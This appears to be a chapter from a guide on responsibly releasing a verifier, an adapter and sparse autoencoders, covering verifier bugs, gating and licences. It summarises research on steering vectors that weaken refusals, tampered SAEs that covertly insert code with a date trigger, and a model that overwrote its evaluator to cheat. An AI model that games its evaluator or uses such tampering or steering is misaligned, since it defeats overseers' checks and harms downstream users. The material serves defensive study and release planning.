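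3. Sandboxing. The lab thinks its verifier doesn't run any code, but a programmer has used Python's `eval` function to turn "1/2" into a number. That function runs whatever the model writes after "Answer:", so the lab replaces it with a function that only reads numbers. A verifier that has to run a model's programs should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and no network access. The model's program must also be unable to change the verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating 99.9% of the time.

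4. Known errors. Two people mark 500 responses by hand, half from the start of training and half from the end. The verifier has rejected 45 of the 300 correct responses, mostly because of LaTeX, and accepted two of the 200 wrong ones. Both of these say "Answer: ." and belong to problems whose reference answer is missing. The program drops the full stop, compares nothing with nothing, and returns 1. Both come from late in training, so the model may have been learning the trick. The lab removes the incomplete problems, makes the program reject blank answers and adds a LaTeX reader. False negatives fall from 15% to 4%, and none of the 200 wrong responses gets through, although the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

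The lab also tests its verifier on some awkward answers that its model never wrote. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends doing this before training. Ray found that Math-Verify accepted all ten test responses that contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer. The lab's verifier rejects these responses because it requires the word "Answer:".

5. Version number. Kydlíček's *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* lists 17 versions of Math-Verify released between January 2025 and January 2026, so the name alone doesn't identify the program that somebody used. The lab trained its adapter with version 1.0 of its verifier, before it made these corrections. It publishes the corrected program as 1.1 and keeps 1.0 available for anyone who wants to reproduce the training, with a warning about `eval`. The adapter's model card names version 1.0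 and gives its error rates.

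## Assessing a sparse autoencoder toolkit before release

The lab's 36 SAEs are by far the largest part of its release, and they have more uses than the adapter or the verifier. Suppose one feature is active whenever the model reads or writes an insult. A researcher can use the feature to explain why a reply was insulting. A website can run comments through the model and flag those that activate the feature. Someone running the model can also amplify the feature to get more insults, or suppress it to get fewer.

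The researcher and the website use the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only to read the model's activations. The encoder turns an activation into features without changing the model's computation, so a wrong reading can mislead people but doesn't affect the model's output.

Amplifying or suppressing a feature is an intervention because it changes the activation that the model's later layers receive. One way to intervene is to add the feature's direction to the activation, as in the steering described earlier. Another is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, usually after editing some features. The reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing the activation changes the model's computation even if nobody edits a feature. Most of the risk in an SAE release comes from interventions, including those by people who mean no harm.

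### What Qwen-Scope can do

*Qwen-Scope* contains 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in each activation | Features in each SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
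| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 |

The Qwen team fitted the SAEs for six of the seven models to the version from before chat training, and those for the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, to a chat version. Most people run chat versions, so they will often use an SAE on a slightly different model from the one it was fitted to.

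The team demonstrated four kinds of use, of which steering is the most familiar. Besides stopping the unwanted Chinese described earlier, the team activated a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical literary style.

The SAEs can also help evaluate benchmarks. One maths problem may ask what percentage of some spools of thread are blue, and another what percentage of some socks are red. A benchmark full of such near-duplicates could rank models almost as well with far fewer questions. The team estimated this redundancy for 17 benchmarks just by counting the features that their questions activated. These estimates correlated strongly (about 0.85) with estimates based on the actual scores of 26 model checkpoints.

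To detect toxic text in data, the team looked for features that were active more often on toxic than clean text, then flagged any text that activated one of a few such features. In English, this rule scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The English features also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

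The team also found safety-related features that its existing training examples didn't activate, and generated new examples to activate them. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones. The model scored 77.75% on a safety test, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 ordinary examples and 78.75% after 120,000. The gain over the 8,000 ordinary examples came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, as the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 22% to 24%.

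The fourth use is further training. By penalising features for particular languages, the team cut the share of replies in which Qwen3-8B strayed into Korean from 0.43% to 0.07%. To stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, the team amplified a repetition feature to produce repetitive responses, then trained the models to avoid them. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did at all three model sizes.

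In the repetition work, the team first tried to steer models towards better answers, but steering wasn't enough for problems that need several exact steps, and it could make the text less fluent. Bad behaviour was easier to induce, so someone with these SAEs could probably make a model behave worse but would struggle to make it more capable. The team concedes that interpretability research doesn't yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse, and tries to make up for this with the prohibitions on its model card.

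### How steering weakens refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six chat models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards or away from traits such as openness and self-awareness, sent it harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

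In one example, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). Adding a simple jailbreak raised the rate to 80%. The rise to 42% was unusually large, as most changes without a jailbreak were under 15 percentage points. Some traits had the opposite effect. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more often, and the Qwen models also refused more harmless requests. A trait's name is therefore a poor guide to how steering towards it will affect a model's safety.

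Li and colleagues think the cause is mostly geometric. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had linked refusal to one direction in a model's activations. In five of the six models, a steering vector's overlap with that direction, positive or negative, explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak. The smallest model showed no such pattern. But when the researchers removed this overlap, the vectors' effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%, so the single direction is at best part of the explanation.

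Developers can cause the same problem while trying to make a model more useful. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three models using only harmless examples. One aim was to make the models write valid JSON, a common data format. On Llama 2 7B, the share of valid outputs rose from 61% to 74%, while the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests rose from 0% to 11.5%. Another aim was to reduce needless refusals. Steering cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised its attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, a harm that far outweighs the gain.

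The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release, and again whenever someone changes the steering vector, its strength or the layers it acts on. A lab that publishes SAEs therefore has reason to test any steering settings it supplies as examples, because people will copy them, often without knowing that a setting meant to change style can also affect refusals.

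### What an SAE adds for someone who has the weights

Neither of these studies used an SAE to find its steering directions. Anyone can find such directions in an open-weight model by recording its activations on two sets of examples and comparing them. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even random directions weakened safeguards, as did directions taken from SAEs.

Once somebody has chosen an intervention, they no longer need the SAE at all. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, edit features and then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the notation used earlier, with $D$ and $c$ for the decoder's matrix and offset and $\delta$ for the edit to the features $z$, the new activation is

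$$h' = \big[D(z + \delta) + c\big] + \big[h - (Dz + c)\big] = h + D\delta$$

The first bracket is the edited reconstruction and the second is the reconstruction error, so their sum simplifies to the original activation plus $D\delta$. If the edit is the same for every token, $D\delta$ is a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 8 kilobytes, compared with about 39 gigabytes for the lab's SAEs. A user could compute the vector once with the SAEs, save it and share it with people who know nothing about SAEs.

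A published SAE mainly saves people the work of searching. Without one, a person has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it before computing a direction, whereas a labelled dictionary lets them browse a list of features. The lab's SAEs together have about 2.4 million features, and some may correspond to behaviours that nobody would have thought to test. The labels could therefore add more misuse risk than the SAE weights do.

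As with adapters that weaken refusals, the extra risk for this model is still small because people can already download unrestricted versions. The risk could be larger for a much more capable model, or if the lab had found and labelled features for a specific dangerous ability. Even then, the model would already need to have that ability.

### SAEs that somebody has tampered with

An SAE can also harm the people who download it. In October, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) reported in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a tampered SAE can change a model's output without changing the model's weights. They altered SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope so that a model writing code would add an unrequested line printing "Hello World", a payload they chose because it is harmless and easy to spot. In each test, they replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction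 and gave the model 139 programming tasks.

With the original SAEs, the models never added the line. The table shows how often they added it with the tampered SAEs and how two standard quality scores changed. "Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives the replacement, and 100% means nothing was lost. Ahlers and colleagues measured quality at three layers per model.

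| Model | Median share of tasks with the added line (range across layers) | Change in loss recovered, in percentage points | Largest rise in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% (84.2% to 98.6%) | 0 to +0.35 | 0.49% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% (66.9% to 95.0%) | −1.11 to −16.33 | 4.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% (50.4% to 97.8%) | −0.18 to −0.53 | 2.78% |

Tampering generally changed the scores only slightly, but Qwen was an exception. At layer 19, its loss recovered fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. A careful tester would notice this drop only with the original score for comparison, because Qwen's untouched SAEs scored as low as 21.5% at one layer. On two tests of how cleanly people can edit features, the tampered and original SAEs scored nearly the same in absolute terms, although one low Qwen score fell by 17% of its value.

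The tampered file could score higher than the original on a test of programming ability. Llama solved 67.6% of the tasks on its own and a median of 20.1% with the original SAEs. It solved 33.8% with the tampered ones.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the added line depend on the year mentioned in the prompt. This worked almost perfectly at one Gemma layer, where the line appeared in 98.6% of tasks with one year and in none with the other. It was unreliable at most layers, and the median share of tasks on which the model behaved as intended with both years was only 9% to 14%, depending on the model.

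The table below applies these results to the checks that a downloader might run.

| Check | Does it catch the tampered SAE? |
|---|---|
| Scanning the file, or using a safe file format | No. As *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains, these measures deal only with code that runs when someone loads a file. |
| Confirming the base model's checksum | No. The model hasn't changed. |
| Looking at which features are active | No. The tampering leaves the encoder alone, so the same activation produces the same features. |
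| Measuring reconstruction and feature editing | Usually not, though loss recovered gives a warning for Qwen. |
| Comparing the SAE's checksum with the publisher's | Yes, if somebody changed the file after publication. No, if the publisher did it. |
| Comparing the model's answers with and without the SAE | Yes, if the line appears every time. If it needs a cue, the prompts have to include that cue. |

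Ahlers and colleagues recommend signing files and comparing behaviour, including when details such as dates and formatting vary. They did not test how well these defences work, but in their experiments the difference between 0% and about 90% would be obvious to anyone who read a handful of answers.

The equation in the previous part suggests another precaution, which is to add back the reconstruction error. If a user does this and edits no features, $\delta$ is zero and $h'$ equals $h$, so tampering with the decoder has no effect. Ahlers and colleagues tested only full replacement, where the decoder's output goes straight into the model. Even with the error added back, a user who edits features will still steer in whatever direction the tampered decoder supplies. Someone who uses the SAE only to read features never runs the decoder.

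### SAEs as a defence

Publishing SAEs can also make models safer. Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich used SAEs that others had published to build a defence against jailbreaks. They compared the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak. They then picked the features that consistently changed and steered them back towards their original values.

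They built the defence using five attacks, then tested it on thirteen, including those five, across four chat models. On all four, it balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar method that steers ordinary activations without an SAE. The advantage was largest on attacks not used to build the defence. But a method that retrains the model reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, and the more the SAE defence improved safety, the worse the models became at following ordinary instructions.

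Earlier work found similar side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering made a model safer but also less accurate and more likely to refuse safe requests. Steering only when a separate classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe avoided much of this damage. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a defence that has the same aim but doesn't use an SAE. It is designed to steer the model towards refusing malicious prompts while leaving its handling of other prompts largely unchanged.

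The lab should count only the benefit that its SAEs add beyond the defences people can build without them. The comparison by Assogba and colleagues is evidence that SAEs have some advantage. An attacker might also gain from it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cautions that reversing the sign of a direction that improves safety may reduce safety instead. The defence is also useful only to people who run a model for others, because an attacker with a private copy will leave it off.

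### Doubts about what SAEs find

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features correspond to anything real in a model. The comparison by Korznikov and colleagues mentioned earlier included SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited features to change one fact without disturbing others.

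The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs found. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK, the type that both Qwen and the invented lab use, found the most, at 43%. In a simpler version, where all the features were equally common, it found 99.9%.

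Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems fair. The Qwen team's repetition feature does make a model repeat itself when someone amplifies it, whatever else the feature may represent. But the team expected it to respond only to endless repetition, and found that it was also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so its label was useful but too narrow.

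The results also help explain the tampering, because tests that barely distinguish a trained SAE from a nearly random one are unlikely to detect a small, deliberate change to the decoder.

### Checking the lab's SAEs

The lab trained its SAEs itself, so it has little reason to fear that someone has already tampered with them. It still has to test how they behave when people use them to intervene on a model, and make later tampering easy to detect. The measurements in this section are invented.

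1. Name the exact model. The SAEs fit the base model, but the lab is also publishing an adapter for that model, and people will use the two together. At layer 18, loss recovered is 96% for the base model and 91% with the adapter loaded. The lab puts both figures on the card.

2. Compare with a nearly random SAE. The lab trains one more SAE for layer 18 and keeps its directions close to their random starting values. At the rates assumed earlier, this costs another $24. The fully trained SAE scores 0.89 for interpretability and the restricted one 0.86. The lab reports both scores and calls its labels "suggested descriptions".

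3. Measure the effect of replacement. The lab replaces the activations at each layer in turn and repeats the exam papers. The base model's mark is 61%. With the reconstruction in place it stays above 55% at most layers, but falls to 30% at layer 2. The lab warns users about layer 2 and makes its code add back the reconstruction error by default.

4. Compare the answers with and without each SAE. With the error added back and no features edited, the answers should be the same apart from tiny rounding effects, so any real difference means there is a bug. The lab then repeats the test with full replacement, using emails, summaries and short programs with various dates and layouts. It looks for anything that the base model wouldn't have written.

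5. Test the steering examples. The toolkit comes with settings for formal style, French and shorter answers. The lab sends each steered model the 200 dangerous requests that it used for the adapter. The base model refuses 188 of them. The formal and French versions refuse 187 and 186, but the version with shorter answers refuses only 151. At half the strength it refuses 185 and its answers are still short, so the lab ships that setting. It can't test 2.4 million features, and the card tells users to repeat the test on any setting of their own.

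6. Check the labels and the passages behind them. A language model wrote the labels after reading the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Two people check 200 labels and find that 31 are too narrow. Some of the passages come from web pages and contain names and telephone numbers, so the lab removes these before publishing any examples. It also leaves out a ready-made setting for suppressing refusals that one of its researchers had saved. The setting would save an attacker some work, and none of the examples needs it.

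7. Write down the risk. The lab's statement reads: "Someone could use these SAEs to weaken the model's refusals. People can already do this without an SAE, so we expect the release to add little risk. We tested three steering settings and have not tested the rest."

8. Sign the files. The lab publishes a signed list of 36 checksums on its own website as well as beside the files, because someone who uploads an altered copy elsewhere could alter the accompanying list too. The card explains that a matching checksum identifies the lab's file but doesn't prove that the file is safe for every use.

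## Choosing between open, gated and withheld release

The lab can choose a level of access between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels of access to generative AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. Later that year, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and distinguished downloads available to anyone from gated ones.

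The lab has five realistic options, which the table lists roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Nothing | Nothing | The lab can't stop misuse or withdraw a faulty file |
| Open code, weights withheld | Use by people who can't train a model | The price of training it again, perhaps with slightly different results | Someone with the skill and the data retrains it |
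| Gated download | Anonymous downloads and, with manual approval, downloads by people the lab turns away | Personal details, and sometimes a wait or a refusal | An approved user reposts the file, or an applicant lies |
| Hosted service | Copying of the file itself | No view of the internals, no offline use, and dependence on the lab to keep it running | Users get round the safeguards, or train an imitation on the outputs |
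| Paper only | Direct use of any file | Nobody can check the results without rebuilding everything | A skilled reader rebuilds it from the description |

The order is approximate because a researcher who needs the weights would rather fill in a form to get them than receive the training code and pay for the computing. The computing would cost little here. On the earlier estimates, a skilled person with the lab's data could reproduce the adapter for $300 and the SAEs for about $860.

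A hosted service runs on the lab's computers, so the lab can see what users request and can cut them off. But Tse and colleagues point out that some interpretability research needs direct access to a model's parameters, and a website for browsing SAE features wouldn't let anyone test a new way of steering. Hosting would suit the verifier even less, because a training run that scores eight responses to each of 50,000 problems makes 400,000 calls, and every call would send somebody's unpublished work to the lab.

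People can also copy much of what a hosted model does by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier.

### Why the lab can't take a release back

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A lab that is unsure about a file can therefore hold it back and publish it later. This is worth doing if the lab has a test to run or somebody to consult, but otherwise it only postpones the benefits.

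Copies of a model can remain available after its original page is deleted. In 2025, 404 Media reported that people had uploaded about 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai deleted them. The uploads had names like "LORA" and "Test model" that hid their purpose, and a separate website listed what each file was and where to find it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each model in its sample 2.4 times on average, and that these copies persist even if the original disappears.

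Corrections may not reach the copies either. If the lab had published version 1.0 of its verifier before it noticed the fault with `eval`, it could have replaced the file on its own page, but people who had already copied the program would have kept the faulty version.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

A gate on Hugging Face is a form that users must complete before they can access the files. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user has to log in, open the model's page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can add its own message and ask for more information, such as a company name, a country or a purpose chosen from a menu, or require the user to tick a box agreeing to a condition. Only individual users can be given access, not whole organisations.

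Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files immediately. If the publisher switches to manual approval, each request waits until somebody accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user can't ask again. A publisher can also screen people elsewhere and approve them with a script. Meta took requests for the first release of Llama 2 on its own website.

The publisher can download a list of everyone who applied for access, with their usernames, full names and email addresses, and the time and outcome of each request. The publisher can't tell from this list what people do with the files, and applicants can type anything into a text field. The publisher can also block users in the European Union, but the site locates users by IP address, which they can disguise.

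A publisher may revoke an approved user's access at any time without notice. The user can then no longer download the files from that page, but keeps any copies they have already made.

The gate covers only one page, so someone who has passed it can upload the same file to another page without a gate. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that Hugging Face doesn't require copies or fine-tuned versions to keep the original's controls. The paper recommends that the site enforce those controls with automatic checks for similar models. It also suggests altering the weights slightly for each download, so that a publisher could trace an unauthorised copy to the person who leaked it.

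Apache 2.0 permits reposting, so a lab that wants to forbid it needs a different licence. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, a user called kno10 told the publisher of a gated model that anybody could lawfully upload an ungated copy, and was considering doing so.

A gate is also more likely to fail as more people pass through it. If each of $n$ approved users independently has a probability $q$ of reposting the file, the chance that at least one of them does is

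$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose $q$, the chance that any one approved user reposts the file, is 0.2% (an invented figure). With 20 approved users, the chance of a repost is about 4%. With 500 it is 63%, and with the 20,000 people who might use the adapter it is practically certain. Gating may prevent reposts when the publisher has chosen a small group of users, but it won't prevent them for a popular file.

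Nobody seems to have counted how often gated files are re-uploaded without gating, but examples are easy to find. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user was waiting for access to several Llama models, and another suggested looking for ungated versions, such as those uploaded by unsloth.

Gating can also block legitimate users. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, appealed after being denied access to one of Meta's SAM 3 models. The user wanted it for non-commercial research on robots and promised to follow the licence.

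### When a gate is worth having

Gates are still fairly unusual. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models that required users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, and models that also required users to share information made up 1.2%. Neither kind had a measurable share in 2022 or earlier.

A gate can record who has agreed to the terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a set of Swiss open models that are licensed under Apache 2.0 but sit behind a gate that records each user's assent to an acceptable use policy. Whether that assent is binding is a matter of contract law. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends gates or contracts to rights holders who need people to comply with their licences, because licence labels often change or disappear as material is passed on. However, people who download a reposted copy do not go through the gate.

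A gate can also be temporary. Hugging Face lists early access to research models as a common use of gating. A month before the Apertus 1.5 release, 15 organisations tested the weights and found problems that the developers had missed. One was a faulty setting that let the larger model keep generating text after calling a software tool and make up the tool's reply. The developers could correct the setting before the public release.

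The lab could run a smaller trial of this kind with a few research groups. It would have to share the files under a temporary agreement that forbids redistribution, because Apache 2.0 would allow any tester to publish them immediately.

### The arguments for openness and for caution

A reader who doubts that the adapter raises the exam mark from 61% to 64% can download it and test it on the same exams. If the lab had published only a paper, the reader would have to trust the lab or train another adapter, and a different result might be due to differences in training.

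Open files also let people investigate questions that their publishers hadn't considered. The tampering experiments by Ahlers and colleagues and the jailbreak defence by Assogba and colleagues relied on SAEs that other groups had published.

Open release also helps people whom large developers don't serve. The Apertus team argues that institutions that can't train a large model from scratch can adapt an open one on their own computers. The team gave Apertus extra training in Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland. In a blind test of translation from German into Sursilvan, one variety of Romansh, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 77.1%, compared with 3.5% for one rival open model and zero for another. The raters came from the team and its professional network, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

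The first reason for caution is that publishers lose control of what they release openly. The Apertus team acknowledges that people can fine-tune open weights to remove safety behaviour and can misuse released models at scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against taking comfort from the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far, and argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety.

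This became a public dispute in July 2026. US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction the labs behind them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI.

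The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix faults. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter and commented that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

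Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

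He disagrees with the letter mainly about who gains more from broad access. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to benefit more. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years.

Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells closed ones. They agree that a blanket ban would be a mistake. Which of them is right probably depends on the field, because a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day, while vaccinating a population takes much longer. Neither position gives the lab a reason to withhold a mathematics adapter. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities, from the mandatory tests.

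### Making a published file checkable

Once copies are circulating, people need a way to tell whether theirs is the one the lab tested. The lab can put the necessary details in a short record beside each file. The adapter's might look like this, with invented values:

```
file             adapter.safetensors
sha256           7c1e...a940
base model       example-8b, revision 4d1a7c0
verifier         version 1.0
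training data    maths-problems, version 3
behaviour test   20 prompts, tolerance 0.02
```

SHA-256 is a common method for computing a file's checksum, also called a hash. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. To show who made a file, the lab signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend loading files in a sandbox.

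The file's "safetensors" extension indicates a format that holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Many older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The verifier is itself a program, so it has no such protection. Its users have to read the code, which is short, or run it in a sandbox.

The record gives the base model's revision as well as its name, because a developer can replace the weights without changing the name. It also names the training data, which too few developers do. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in their metadata.

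The behaviour test is for converted copies. People often compress model files to run them on cheaper computers, which changes the hash even if nobody has done anything wrong. Compression can also break the model. During the Apertus trial, one tester found that 8-bit compression did almost no damage, but 4-bit compression of one part of the smaller model made it produce invalid numbers.

The lab therefore publishes 20 prompts and, for each, the probability that the adapted model gives to a particular first token. Users run the same prompts and check that every probability is within 0.02 of the lab's figure. Comparing whole answers would be less reliable, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Like other behavioural tests, this one can miss a backdoor that is triggered only by a specific cue.

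### What the lab decides

The lab decides against gating the adapter. Because the adapter is likely to have many users and its licence allows reposting, a gate would mainly leave the lab with thousands of email addresses to manage. Instead, the lab sets up a corrections mailing list that anyone can join.

The table assumes that the base model is under Apache 2.0 and that the earlier tests came out as described.

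| Part of the release | Decision | Fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Publish openly, unmerged | No other offline model comes close to its exam marks. The lab would warn the makers of exam software and publish after they had had time to respond. |
| Verifier | Publish openly | It scores success at something hazardous, such as damaging a water-treatment plant. The lab would describe it in a paper and keep the code. |
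| SAE weights | Publish openly | They expose a dangerous ability that cheaper methods of steering miss. The lab would keep them and offer supervised access. |
| SAE labels | Publish openly as suggested descriptions | Some point to features for a specific dangerous ability. The lab would share those labels only with researchers it had vetted. |
| Setting that suppresses refusals | Withhold | Several teams need the same setting to compare their defences. |
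| Problems written after training | Withhold, and test other people's models on request | Outsiders dispute the adapter's 63% mark. The lab would publish half the problems and write replacements. |

The arguments for and against releasing the labels are the most evenly balanced. Withholding the labels wouldn't stop a determined attacker, because anyone with the SAE weights can have a language model write new ones. But it would deny a ready-made index to everyone else, including the researchers who are the main reason for publishing SAEs. For an 8-billion-parameter model that people can already download without its safeguards, convenience for researchers matters more than hindering less determined attackers.

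Withholding works better for the test problems, because other developers don't need a copy. They can send the lab a model and get back a score, and nobody outside the lab can train on the unreleased problems.

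## Writing responsible-use terms and attaching them

The lab is publishing the adapter, the verifier and the SAEs openly, so it can't control who downloads them. It can still ask people to use the files carefully, which doesn't conflict with Apache 2.0. If it tries to require careful use, that requirement belongs in the licence or a contract.

### The forms available

The table compares six forms. The last of them, OpenMDW, is a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for machine learning models.

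| Form | What users learn about acceptable use | What the publisher claims to require |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 alone | Nothing | Notices and a copy of the licence when people pass the files on |
| Apache 2.0 with a request | What the files are for, and what the publisher hopes people won't do with them | The same as Apache 2.0 alone |
| Apache 2.0 with a separate use policy | Anything from one vague sentence to a long list of forbidden uses | Compliance with the policy, which Apache 2.0 doesn't mention |
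| RAIL | A list of forbidden uses in the licence itself | Compliance with the list |
| Custom licence with a use policy built in | A list of forbidden uses, often among commercial terms | Compliance with all of it, including extras such as Meta's naming rule |
| OpenMDW | Nothing | The licence text and notices when people pass the files on |

McDuff and colleagues describe how Microsoft publishes the weights of its Phi models under open source licences, reminds users to obey the law and asks them to think carefully before using the models for anything high-risk.

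A separate policy may contain less than a request, even though it sounds stricter. OpenAI's two-sentence policy for gpt-oss names no forbidden uses, so users can't learn from it what OpenAI considers dangerous. Because it only requires users to obey the law, it hardly conflicts with Apache 2.0.

A longer policy easily can. Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 with a policy against gambling, which is legal in many countries. The licence lets a casino use the model and the policy forbids it. Chae and colleagues think the licence often prevails in such a conflict, because section 2 grants broad rights and section 4 has a complete list of the conditions on redistribution. (They also cite section 9 to show that users needn't accept the licence, but that section is about warranties.)

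A RAIL or a custom licence avoids the contradiction by making the limits part of the permission. Chae and colleagues compared the use policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under a RAIL. All five prohibit harming people, breaking the law and deceiving people, but their other restrictions differ. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence restricts some medical and legal uses, while Qwen's policy has rules on protecting minors.

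Two policies can also prohibit the same thing with different results. McDuff and colleagues compare clauses on harassment. The RAIL from BigScience, the research project that built the BLOOM language model, forbids using a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Google's older Gemma policy prohibits generating "content that may harm" people, including by helping someone to bully them. The BigScience clause allows a novelist to write a scene of playground bullying, because the novelist isn't trying to harass anyone, but Google's clause could prohibit the same scene if someone thought it may harm a reader.

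### How common they are

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 425 (85%) had an explicit licence, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 models (21.2%) had a use policy. For 89 of them, the policy was in a custom licence or a RAIL, and the other 17 were Gemma models.

Alibaba has published a policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would almost double the share with a policy, to about 40%. That count would be generous, since a user could read everything on a model's page without learning that the policy exists.

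Less popular models often have no licence. In May, almost 70% of all Hugging Face models had none, according to a count by the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026). Among those with a licence, Apache 2.0 was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family (RAILs that allow general use) came next.

In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL-type licences on 12.1% of licensed models and open source licences on 61.5%. An earlier study they cite found that the RAIL share rose from almost nothing to more than 20% in the 18 months after mid-2022. McDuff and colleagues describe RAIL adoption as growing, but unless the two studies counted differently, the share has fallen since then.

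### What people put in a RAIL

McDuff and colleagues run a free online tool that writes RAILs. The user chooses whether the licence allows research only, open use or proprietary use, and then whether it covers a model, source code, an application or a combination. The tool inserts ten mandatory clauses and offers fifteen optional ones. Each finished licence has an identifier and a record of the template version, so others can check where the text came from.

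Between March 2024 and May 2025, people created 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests. Research-only licences were the most common type. More than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code, which slightly surprised the researchers because earlier RAILs had mostly covered models and their applications. About half of the users customised the clauses. They tended to choose the most restrictions for models and the fewest for source code.

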